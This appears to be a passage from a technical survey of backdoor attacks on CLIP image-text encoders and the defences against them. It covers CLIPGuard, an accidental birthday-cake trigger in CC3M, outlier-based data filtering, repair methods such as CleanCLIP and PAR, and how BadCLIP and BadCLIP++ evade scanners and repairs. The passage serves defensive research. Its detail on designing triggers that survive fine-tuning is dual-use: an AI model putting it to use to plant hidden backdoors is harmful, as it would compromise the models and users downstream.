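CLIPGuard divides the picture into a grid, usually 8 × 8, and masks one cell at a time. Where masking moves the embedding most, a segmentation model outlines the objects or marks in that area. CLIPGuard then removes each outlined segment s, fills the gap with plausible background and scores the result, x̂_s:

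$$
\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\lVert I(\hat x_s)-I(x)\rVert+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left[\cos(I(x),T_t)-\cos(I(\hat x_s),T_t)\right]
$$

The first term measures how far the embedding moves. The second measures how much less similar the picture becomes to its k best-matching captions, and the weights α and β balance the two. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system classifies the filled-in version.

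The method needs no weights, gradients or training data, but it still needs some class texts because the second term requires candidate captions. One of its thresholds also depends on the dataset, so a defender would need representative images to set it.

All the experiments used a CLIP ViT-B/16. On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the average ASR of four standard attacks from 98.41% to 3.22%, but accuracy also fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no detection or false alarm rates, but the six-point loss in accuracy means the method damaged at least some clean pictures. This can happen because covering the only object in a clean photograph also moves its embedding. A check took 0.16 seconds on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on larger pictures. The experiments included no attack designed to evade CLIPGuard.

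The results on larger images are doubtful. The paper reports using a ten-class subset of ImageNet chosen to be easy, yet accuracy before any defence is only 56% to 62%, about what CLIP scores on all 1,000 classes. The undefended figures for BadCLIP, 58.60% accuracy and 98.80% ASR, are also close to those *BadCLIP++* reports for a ResNet-50 CLIP on the full test. The low ASR of 5.92% for Blended is also puzzling, because its trigger covers the whole image and should survive the removal of one region. Triggers like INACTIVE's, which also alter the whole image, should be equally hard to cut out.

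### Comparisons with BDetCLIP

None of the papers introducing these methods compares its results with BDetCLIP's. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy discuss BDetCLIP but don't run it, and the DEFUSE experiments don't include it.

*BadCLIP++* tests DeDe, BDetCLIP, STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo on a ResNet-50 CLIP fine-tuned with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. Detection was good for BadNet and WaNet, weaker for BadCLIP, and close to guessing for the paper's own attack. The discussion ranks the attacks, not the detectors, so it doesn't establish whether DeDe or BDetCLIP is better.

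Results from separate studies don't settle the question either, because DeDe's figures vary so much. Hou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.925 for DeDe against BadCLIP, but when the DEFUSE study repeated the test, DeDe performed close to chance.

### When the embedding keeps the picture's own content

DeDe and DEFUSE work only if the trigger removes much of the picture's content from its embedding. TrojanDec and CLIPGuard work only if covering the trigger changes the embedding a lot. Standard poisoning usually satisfies both conditions. In the encoder that Bansal and colleagues examined, the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its triggered copy was only about 0.2.

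Zero-shot classification doesn't require so large a change. Consider again the invented dog picture, with a similarity of 0.29 to the dog caption D and 0.14 to the banana caption T. Suppose the trigger merely exchanges these two values. The smallest movement that does this reflects the embedding across the boundary where both captions match equally well. If the captions have a similarity of c to each other, the similarity between the old and new embeddings is

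$$
\cos(I(x),I(x'))=1-\frac{(0.29-0.14)^2}{1-c}
$$

With c = 0.7, the similarity is 0.925. The label changes from "dog" to "banana", which now leads by the same margin that "dog" had before, while the embedding remains almost the same. A harmless Blended pattern moved embeddings further in Bansal and colleagues' clean encoder, where the similarity was 0.80. If the captions are more alike, with c = 0.9, the embedding has to move further and the similarity falls to 0.775.

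A picture generated from such an embedding would probably still show a dog, so DEFUSE would accept it. Covering the trigger would lower the similarity only to 0.925, which is within TrojanDec's upper group. CLIPGuard's caption term might not help, because the picture's similarity to "banana" falls by as much as its similarity to "dog" rises. If both captions are among the k best matches, the changes cancel. An attacker has even more leeway in image search, since the target only has to appear among the first few results.

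This calculation shows what is geometrically possible, which may be hard for an attacker to achieve in training. Ordinary poisoned captions mention only the target, which encourages the encoder to discard everything else in the image. *BadCLIP++* mixes the target into the original captions, so some of that other content remains useful during training. But it also pulls triggered images into a tight cluster near real pictures of the target, so we can't attribute its success against detectors to retained content alone.

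A clearer case is the backdoor that Bai and colleagues hid in a prompt network. Its trigger changes the image embedding only slightly, so a check that examines only the image encoder's output would have little to detect. None of these methods has been tested against this backdoor.

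## An accidental trigger in Conceptual Captions and the need for clean data

Repair by fine-tuning depends on clean data, and most studies take that data from CC3M. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that CC3M contains a repeated picture of a birthday cake that seems to work as a trigger, although nobody appears to have planted it. They found it while testing a method that removes poisoned pairs from training data by looking for images with unusually isolated embeddings.

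### The birthday cake

Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that were still online, ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were, and looked through the top of the list by hand. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Others were similar pictures of a cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". CC3M contains 798 of these cake images, about 0.03% of the data, which is more than the 300 poisoned pairs Carlini and Terzis needed for the first CLIP backdoor.

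The caption in each of these pairs fits the picture, as in a label-consistent attack, so a filter for mismatched captions would keep them. The wording suggests that the pictures come from a set of stock illustrations, which would explain the repetition without an attacker.

To find out whether models had learned a trigger from the cakes, Huang and colleagues used trigger inversion with a mask m and a pattern t, as InverTune does. The search minimises

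$$
-\cos\big(I(\tilde x),T_{\text{cake}}\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\left[\text{TV}(m)+\text{TV}(t)\right]
$$

where T_cake is the embedding of the cake caption and TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patterns. The paper prints the first term without the minus sign, but the search only makes sense if it raises the similarity.

The recovered pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on ImageNet pictures with their own model. When they repeated the search on a public ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models, the ASR was 98.92%. ImageNet has no class for birthday cakes, so the cake caption presumably served as an extra label.

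#### How strong the evidence is

Universal adversarial perturbations can also push many images towards one label in a model without a backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues searched twice for a pattern that matches "a photo of great white shark". The two patterns had ASRs of only 45.37% and 13.09%.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures while the shark searches started from random values. A search that started from a photograph of a shark might have done much better. The paper also doesn't give the size of the recovered patterns. This matters because a picture mostly covered by a cake should match a caption about a cake, even in a model that has learned nothing unusual.

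The result for the public model is also harder to interpret than it looks, because OpenCLIP trained that model on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the cakes CC12M contains. The repeated picture and the high ASR make an accidental backdoor plausible, but they don't prove that the repetition caused it. Removing the 798 pairs, retraining the model and repeating the search would be a more decisive test.

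### Why poisoned images look isolated

Poisoned training moves triggered images close to one another and away from everything else. In the full dataset, a triggered image would therefore have more than 200 others nearby and might not look isolated. But Huang and colleagues compare each image only with a random batch of 2,048 pairs. If 0.01% of the pairs are poisoned, a batch contains an average of 0.2 triggered images, so the nearest neighbours of a triggered image are almost all clean images, which are far away. The paper presents batches as a way to save computation, but they also seem essential to the method.

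The simplest score is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 16 in most tests. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) compares this distance with the same distance for each of the neighbours:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here q is the embedding being examined, NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and d_k is the distance from an embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour. If a clean image and its neighbours all have a d_k of 0.6, the score is 1. If a triggered image has a d_k of 0.9 and its neighbours have a d_k of 0.6, the score is 1.5.

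Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power before averaging. The power is the local intrinsic dimensionality around the neighbour, which measures how quickly the number of points grows with distance. With a power of 4, the triggered image's score rises from 1.5 to about 5.1.

These scores should fail when a batch contains more than k triggered images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch has about 205 triggered images, and SLOF's AUROC for a patch trigger fell to 0.630. Raising k to 256 restored it to almost 1. At a rate of 1%, a batch has about 20, yet detection was perfect with k = 16, so the number of triggered images per batch doesn't fully explain when detection fails.

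### Detection and filtering of planted triggers

The table gives AUROC for attacks that Huang and colleagues planted in CC3M, with poisoning rates between 0.01% and 0.1%.

| Attack | ResNet-50, k-th neighbour | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, k-th neighbour | ViT-B/16, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| Label-consistent | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| WaNet | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.956 |
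| Blended | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.783 | 0.868 |

Detection was almost perfect with a ResNet-50, except for the label-consistent attack. It was less reliable with a vision transformer, where the simplest score often beat DAO. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains. On the larger CC12M, DAO's AUROC for the label-consistent attack was 0.897, even with a ResNet-50.

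False alarms matter much less here than in a check on users' images. To catch 95% of the patch-trigger images, DAO with a ResNet-50 wrongly flags 0.28% of clean ones. That is about 30 clean images for every triggered one, but only about 6,400 out of 2.3 million, which a training run can easily do without. For the label-consistent attack, catching 95% of triggered images means discarding 11% of the clean data.

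Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained ResNet-50 models from scratch. For the last column, they added a self-supervised loss to the training objective. Each cell shows clean ImageNet accuracy followed by ASR, both in percent.

| Attack | All data | 10% removed | 10% removed, with self-supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 17.0 / 100.0 | 16.2 / 0.0 | 17.4 / 0.0 |
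| Label-consistent | 17.1 / 95.0 | 16.7 / 0.0 | 17.5 / 0.0 |
| Colour filter | 16.7 / 78.7 | 16.1 / 9.6 | 17.4 / 0.3 |
| WaNet | 16.2 / 83.8 | 16.7 / 0.5 | 17.6 / 0.1 |
| Blended | 16.8 / 75.9 | 15.8 / 0.6 | 17.5 / 0.0 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 16.2 / 74.7 | 16.4 / 15.0 | 17.6 / 0.2 |

Accuracy fell by at most one point, probably because many of the discarded images were placeholders or other noise. Filtering missed enough poisoned pairs that the colour-filter attack and the three-trigger attack still left a weak backdoor. Adding self-supervision removed these backdoors. Bansal and colleagues had found that self-supervision seldom helped during training on unfiltered data, so it seems to work only once most of the poisoned pairs have been removed.

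#### Cost and adaptive attacks

Scoring CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or about one GPU-hour. But the scores come from a model that must first be trained on the suspect data, which takes about 100 GPU-hours, and training the final model on the filtered data takes about as long. Scoring time should grow in proportion to the dataset, because the batch size stays the same. Scoring LAION-400M would take roughly 175 GPU-hours, which is little compared with training a model on it twice.

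In the adaptive test, the attacker added a penalty on the SLOF scores of triggered images during training. This failed, and SLOF's AUROC rose slightly to 1. However, the test assumes that the attacker controls training, whereas an owner who filters a dataset normally does the training. A more realistic attacker would choose hard-to-detect poisoned pairs, perhaps by combining label-consistent captions with several triggers.

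### Other defences during training

Besides filtering, people who train on data they don't trust can use RoCLIP, from *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), or its successor SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP first trains briefly with mostly self-supervised losses, then sorts the pairs into safe and risky ones. It matches images with captions only for the safe pairs and uses just the self-supervised losses for the risky ones. When Huang and colleagues ran SafeCLIP on their poisoned data, it stopped the patch trigger completely but left an ASR of 53.6% for Blended. Sorting can also waste much of the data. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCLIP classes more than 70% of clean pairs as risky at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

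Their own method, OTCCLIP, replaces captions as RoCLIP does but compares parts of the image with individual words. The distance between an image and a caption is

$$
\min_{A\ge 0}\ \sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\,(1-s_{uv})
$$

where s_uv is the similarity between image region u and word v, and A_uv is the share of the match assigned to them. Each region and each word has a fixed total share, so a single region can't account for the whole match. This is a plausible reason why a small trigger would have less influence on the choice of caption, though it applies less clearly to triggers that change every region. A further term makes the calculation faster. OTCCLIP gives each image the closest caption from a random pool and also uses optimal transport to align regions with words during training. Zhang and colleagues report that ASR fell to zero in most of their tests.

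All these methods require access to the training data and control of the training run. Someone who downloads a finished checkpoint usually has neither, and a publisher who planted the backdoor had no reason to use these methods. Retraining from scratch would mean collecting and filtering hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, so it is more practical to repair the checkpoint with a smaller set of clean data.

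### When the repair data contains poison

The clean set used for repair often isn't fully clean. In the CleanCLIP paper, Bansal and colleagues assume in one place that their copy of CC3M is clean, and elsewhere describe the 100,000 pairs they used for repair as verified. They knew which pairs they had poisoned themselves, but the data could already have contained other triggers. At a share of 0.03%, a random sample of 100,000 CC3M pairs would contain about 30 of the birthday cakes, and the 250,000 pairs used for PAR would contain about 75.

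The cakes don't invalidate the results for planted triggers, because they are unrelated to the caption "banana". But repair on such a sample would probably preserve the cake trigger, since the ordinary contrastive loss still rewards the match between picture and caption.

A real attacker's pairs would be a bigger problem. If 1,500 of CC3M's three million pairs are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 contains about 50. Verma and colleagues tested CleanCLIP with only five. In the PAR study, Singh and colleagues put 50 poisoned pairs among 250,000, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained 1,250 at their original poisoning rate. Both tests therefore represent a defender who has already removed at least 90% of the poison. The remaining poison still undid much of CleanCLIP's repair, and five triggered pictures did the same to GARD's.

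PAR did better against Blended-Stripes, with an ASR of 11.4% in caption retrieval, compared with 5.0% after repair on clean pairs. But Blended-Stripes is one of the triggers PAR removes most easily. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with the striped patch, which still works even after repair on clean pairs. The triggers and encoders differed between these tests, so the results don't show which method is most robust.

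A defender can avoid the attacker's dataset by using labelled photographs or synthetic pairs, with some loss of accuracy or retrieval performance. The defender could also use the suspect encoder to score how isolated each candidate repair pair is. Because the encoder has already learned the trigger, triggered images should stand out without further training. Huang and colleagues tested their scores only on the data used to train the encoder, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a separate repair set.

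## BadCLIP, an attack tried against all three kinds of defence

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed BadCLIP to survive scans and repairs. Later studies also used it to test input checks, so it is the closest thing to a common test for defences of CLIP. Bai and colleagues used the same name for a different attack, which hides a backdoor in a prompt network.

An ordinary trigger has no association with the target in CLIP before the poisoning. BadCLIP's trigger is a small patch that the original model already embeds close to both captions about the target and photographs of it. Liang and colleagues argue that planting the backdoor therefore changes the model little, and that fine-tuning on clean pictures of the target does little to disturb the backdoor.

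*BadCLIP* poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP with "banana" as the target and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.81%, while accuracy fell from 59.69% to 58.60%. The paper assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and controls its training, such as someone who republishes a checkpoint. The poisoned pairs would also work on a victim who trains in the ordinary way, but the attacker still needs a model, not necessarily the victim's, to compute the trigger. In tests for *BadCLIP++*, the 2026 successor, a BadCLIP trigger computed on the ResNet-50 had an ASR of 89.26% on a poisoned ViT-B/32. *BadCLIP++* also reports that the BadCLIP patch never worked in photographs of real scenes, so BadCLIP mainly threatens systems that accept digital images.

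The best evidence that BadCLIP's triggered images lie near real photographs of the target comes from a linear classifier. Liang and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained the classifier on 50,000 clean ImageNet images. BadCLIP's ASR was 99.14%, while five other attacks stayed below 0.2%. The other attacks' triggered images match the banana caption but apparently not real bananas, so a classifier trained only on photographs rarely labels them as bananas. Such attacks don't fail on every encoder, since a BadNet trigger still worked in a similar test by Bansal and colleagues on an encoder trained from scratch.

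The claim that the model changes little has weaker support. Liang and colleagues infer it from the results of a DECREE scan and don't report how far the weights moved.

### DECREE passes the encoder

DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored when its norm is below 0.1. Liang and colleagues measured a norm of 0.136 for BadCLIP, so DECREE missed it. The four other attacks they scanned had norms between 0.017 and 0.054, and the clean encoder had a norm of 0.167. A threshold of 0.15 would have caught BadCLIP, but one clean encoder is too few to show how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

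BadCLIP's patch covers 0.5% of the image, which corresponds to a norm of about 0.005. The trigger DECREE found was about 27 times as large. The patch may not make the embeddings of triggered images as similar as DECREE requires, or the search may be unable to find such a specific pattern. The similarity between those embeddings would help show which explanation is right, but Liang and colleagues don't report it.

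*BadCLIP++* reports a 30% detection rate for DECREE on BadCLIP. It reports only 20% on BadEncoder, although BadEncoder's norm in the 2024 scan was 0.054, well inside the detectable range. All the rates in that comparison are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten models per attack, so the rates are imprecise.

### What the repairs leave

The table lists the ASR on ImageNet after repair. The studies used different encoders, clean data and versions of the attack, so the rows are not a ranking.

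| Repair | Source | ASR left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | Liang and colleagues | 92.5% |
| CleanCLIP | Niu and colleagues | 90.2% |
| CleanCLIP | Liang and colleagues | 89.6% |
| CleanCLIP | Xun and colleagues | 69.9% |
| CleanCLIP | Singh and colleagues | 40.1% |
| PAR | Singh and colleagues | 30.4% |
| CleanerCLIP | Xun and colleagues | 17.9% |
| CleanerCLIP | *BadCLIP++* | 1.6% |
| GARD | Wang, Cai and colleagues | 0.8% |

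InverTune kept attack success rates below 0.2% even against two versions of BadCLIP built to resist it, but it failed when Wang and colleagues replaced the trigger patch with a pattern covering the whole image.

The evidence for the two prompt-based repairs is less specific. RVPT left an ASR of 2.76% against the strongest attacks designed for multimodal models. CBPT averaged 0.39% over seven attacks, so none of the seven exceeded about 2.7%. BadCLIP should be hard for CBPT to defend against because CBPT changes only the text for each class. If triggered images lie among real banana images in embedding space, a new description of "banana" can't easily match the real images without also matching the triggered ones.

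Kuang and colleagues report that Adversarial Backdoor Defense left BadCLIP's ASR 53.64 points lower than CleanCLIP did. Adversarial Backdoor Defense, InverTune and GARD all use adversarial changes to clean images. These methods may work well against BadCLIP because its trigger resembles an adversarial patch. The attacker computed the trigger to move images towards the target in a model without a backdoor. GARD's results fit this explanation, since its repair of BadCLIP depended on the part that trains against patches.

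PAR's lead over CleanCLIP depends on the encoder and the task. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues also measured caption retrieval, where CleanCLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 62.6% and PAR reduced it to 31.2%. On ViT-B/32, the success rate on ImageNet was 19.6% with CleanCLIP and 18.2% with PAR, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 3.1 points across PAR runs on ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues reconstructed the ViT-B/32 attack themselves and planted it with their usual poisoning procedure, so it may be weaker than the original.

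A defender who has the poisoned dataset can try to stop the backdoor during training. In the *BadCLIP++* tests, the original BadCLIP still had an ASR of 90.13% against RoCLIP. SafeCLIP reduced the ASR to 0.12%, but accuracy was only 16.34%. UBT, which identifies suspicious pairs and makes the model unlearn them, reduced the ASR to 0.02% with an accuracy of 53.38%.

### CleanCLIP leaves 90% in one study and 40% in another

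The highest and lowest CleanCLIP results, 90.2% and 40.1%, come from the BDetCLIP and PAR papers respectively. In the BDetCLIP paper, Niu and colleagues say only that the encoder was attacked with BadCLIP and then repaired with CleanCLIP. They don't give the learning rate or the amount of clean data with the result. The original BadCLIP study, which does describe its repair, reports a similar figure of 89.6%, which suggests that the settings were similar.

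| | Liang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy / ASR before repair | 58.60 / 98.81 | 58.6 / 98.8 |
| Clean CC3M pairs | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000045 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 |
| Accuracy / ASR after repair | 53.98 / 89.60 | 53.8 / 40.1 |

The attack is the same in both columns. Singh and colleagues downloaded the patch and the poisoned ResNet-50 that Liang and colleagues published, and the figures before repair agree. Both groups tested zero-shot labelling on ImageNet's validation images with "banana" as the target. The repair settings are therefore the likely cause of the gap of almost 50 points. Accuracy after repair is nearly identical, so a defender who could measure only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the better settings.

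Singh and colleagues used a learning rate more than four times as high. A higher rate had also helped CleanCLIP against their striped patch. With that patch, doubling the batch size raised the ASR after repair from 62.3% to 79.3%. They chose their settings by ASR on that trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. But they then used the same settings against BadCLIP, so they did not tune CleanCLIP to this attack.

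It is unclear how much clean data the original study used, because the main text of *BadCLIP* gives 100,000 pairs but the supplementary material gives "10K". Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough measure of how far a repair can move the weights. If Liang and colleagues made ten passes over the data, as in the original CleanCLIP experiments, their repair could move the weights about 72% as far as Singh and colleagues' repair if they used 100,000 pairs, but only about 7% as far if they used 10,000. A high remaining ASR would be unsurprising in the second case.

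More clean data from another source didn't stop the attack either. Liang and colleagues still measured an ASR of 87.21% with 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions and 79.96% with 85,000 from COCO, according to the supplementary material of *BadCLIP*. Accuracy was below 50% in both cases.

*BadCLIP++* also lists 89.60% for CleanCLIP, but it probably reuses the 2024 measurement, since its table repeats several of the 2024 results to the second decimal. For the SIG trigger, the repeated results seem to be shifted by one column, because the 80.38% listed after ordinary fine-tuning was the ASR before any repair in 2024. Several papers that report "about 90%" may therefore rely on one set of experiments.

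The choice of baseline changes how good a new defence looks. PAR's 30.4% is 59 points better than the CleanCLIP result in the BadCLIP paper, but only 10 points better than Singh and colleagues' own CleanCLIP run. Adversarial Backdoor Defense's 53.64-point advantage is about as large as the gain from better CleanCLIP settings alone. In a fair comparison, both methods would start from the same checkpoint, reach similar accuracy and be tuned with equal effort.

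Two groups can get similar results on an easy trigger and still disagree on a hard one. For BadNet, the two groups measured similar ASRs after CleanCLIP, 17.1% and 14.5%, even though they had planted the backdoor differently. For CleanerCLIP, the results differ even on which attack is harder to remove. Its developers measured ASRs of 0.45% for BadNet and 17.85% for BadCLIP, while *BadCLIP++* reports 38.77% and 1.61%.

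### Why a failed repair can help a detector

BDetCLIP did poorly on BadCLIP until CleanCLIP had first tried to repair the encoder. Niu and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Encoder | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned with BadCLIP | 0.794 | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.694 |
| After CleanCLIP, with 90.2% ASR left | 0.732 | 0.510 | 0.433 | 0.909 |

The repair barely lowered the ASR, yet BDetCLIP improved greatly while the other three detectors got worse. Niu and colleagues don't test why.

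One conjecture is that BadCLIP places triggered images among real photographs of bananas in the embedding space. They should then score much like those photographs against BDetCLIP's two sets of class descriptions. During the repair, clean pairs would keep the embeddings of ordinary photographs in place, but not those of triggered images. The triggered images could drift away from real bananas and still be closer to the banana caption than to any other, so they would keep the wrong label but have unusual embeddings.

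The linear classifier results offer some support for this. Liang and colleagues found that CleanCLIP reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 99.14% to 66.40% with a linear classifier, but only from 98.81% to 89.60% with zero-shot labels. CleanCLIP therefore weakened the resemblance to real photographs more than the match with the caption. However, the two measurements use different classifiers, and the detection test may have used a different encoder.

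The improvement could also come from changes to the text encoder. CleanCLIP retrains it, which changes the embeddings of the two sets of descriptions and rotates BDetCLIP's decision boundary. This rotation could by chance raise the AUROC even if the triggered images' embeddings had hardly changed. Scoring the repaired encoder's images with the old text embeddings would help to separate these explanations. The result also covers only one target label, and BDetCLIP's performance on other attacks varied with the target.

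The combination would still let many triggered images through, although Niu and colleagues call it the most powerful defence against BadCLIP at the time. If the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.909 means that it catches about 60% of triggered images at a false alarm rate of 5%, up from 18% before the repair. With an ASR of 90.2%, around 36% of all triggered images would pass the check and receive the label "banana". PAR alone left an ASR of 30.4% and refused no clean images.

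Among the other input checks, DEFUSE caught most of BadCLIP's triggered images but raised many false alarms, and DeDe's results varied widely between studies.

### BadCLIP++ and nineteen defences

*BadCLIP++*, released in February 2026, describes a successor to BadCLIP that keeps triggered images in a tighter cluster near real pictures of the target. An attacker who controls training can also keep the weights close to the original model's. On OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP, the attack had an ASR of 99.99%, and the model's accuracy was 58.92%. In photographs of real scenes, BadCLIP++ had an ASR of 65.03%, while BadCLIP never worked.

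The abstract states that ASR stays above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Eleven of the nineteen are detectors or data filters, which the paper judges by other measures. The remaining eight are four repairs and four methods used during training:

| Defence | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 92.50% | 99.99% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60% | 99.98% |
| CleanerCLIP | 1.61% | 96.32% |
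| TSC, a repair based on symmetries in the weights | 96.57% | 99.99% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 99.68% | 99.91% |
| UBT | 0.02% | 98.67% |
| RoCLIP | 90.13% | 97.05% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Four of the eight results contradict the abstract. SafeCLIP stops the attack, but its accuracy of 15.21% makes the encoder useless. In the other three, the backdoor still works almost every time, so the main conclusion holds for these defences. Given where the 89.60% probably comes from, the 99.98% beside it may also reflect a mild version of CleanCLIP. A run with Singh and colleagues' settings would be a better test.

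Much of the backdoor's persistence comes from the attacker's control over training. When the attacker only supplied poisoned data, the ASR was 98.92% before repair and 81.13% after CleanCLIP, below the original BadCLIP's 89.60%. The near-perfect figures therefore apply to a malicious publisher who controls training, and someone who only slips pairs into a web dataset would do less well.

Detection was also weak. DECREE flagged 10% of the backdoored models. Two other scanners did slightly better, with MM-BD flagging 30% and SEER 20%, but each also flagged 10% of clean models. The outlier score DAO, which Huang and colleagues used to clean CC3M, found 68.38% of the poisoned pairs. At that rate, about 470 of 1,500 poisoned pairs would remain in the data, more than the 300 used for the first CLIP backdoor.

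The tests cover CLIP with a ResNet-50, CLIP with a ViT-B/32, and three other image-text models (ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL). With a trigger computed only on the ResNet-50 and no special training, ASR was 98.74% on ViT-B/32, 86.11% on FLAVA, 78.87% on ALBEF and 76.92% on UniCL. These four rates average 85%, but the paper's introduction reports an average above 99% across architectures and real-world tests.

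#### The persistence theorem

*BadCLIP++* also offers a proof that clean fine-tuning need not weaken the backdoor. It rests on a bound for the change in the backdoor loss, the loss on triggered test images, after one step of fine-tuning:

$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2
$$

Here η is the learning rate, g_ft is the gradient of the clean fine-tuning loss, g_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and κ limits the curvature of the backdoor loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, and a small enough step makes the backdoor no worse. The theorem gives conditions under which the gradients don't oppose each other:

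- The average embedding of triggered images lies within a small distance ε of the average for real pictures of the target.
- The averages for target and non-target pictures are more than Kε apart, where K measures how unevenly changes in the weights affect the embeddings.
- The encoders are smooth, and the loss that matches poisoned images with their captions stays small throughout the step.
- The step is small and uses only clean data.

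The second condition can be hard to meet. Embeddings have length one, so two average embeddings can be at most 2 apart. If K were 100, the average embedding of triggered images would have to be within 0.02 of the average for real target pictures.

The third condition assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to show. If poisoned images still match their captions after the step, the backdoor has largely survived it. The theorem also shows only that the inner product of the gradients is not negative. If that product is zero, the second term allows the backdoor loss to rise at any learning rate. The bound covers only one step, while a repair takes thousands.

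The supplementary material of *BadCLIP* contains an earlier version of the argument, which simply assumes that the gradients don't conflict. Singh and colleagues' repair cut the BadCLIP model's ASR from 98.8% to 40.1%, so the conclusion can fail over a full repair. The theorem for BadCLIP++ applies even less to PAR, because PAR is designed to push the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model.

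PAR, InverTune, RVPT, CBPT, GARD and Adversarial Backdoor Defense are not among the nineteen defences. The published tests of PAR, InverTune and GARD used the original BadCLIP or variants of it, so their low ASRs can't be assumed to hold against BadCLIP++. GARD and InverTune would be the most informative to test against BadCLIP++, because neither relies on clean fine-tuning alone and the theorem gives no reason to expect their search for adversarial changes to fail.
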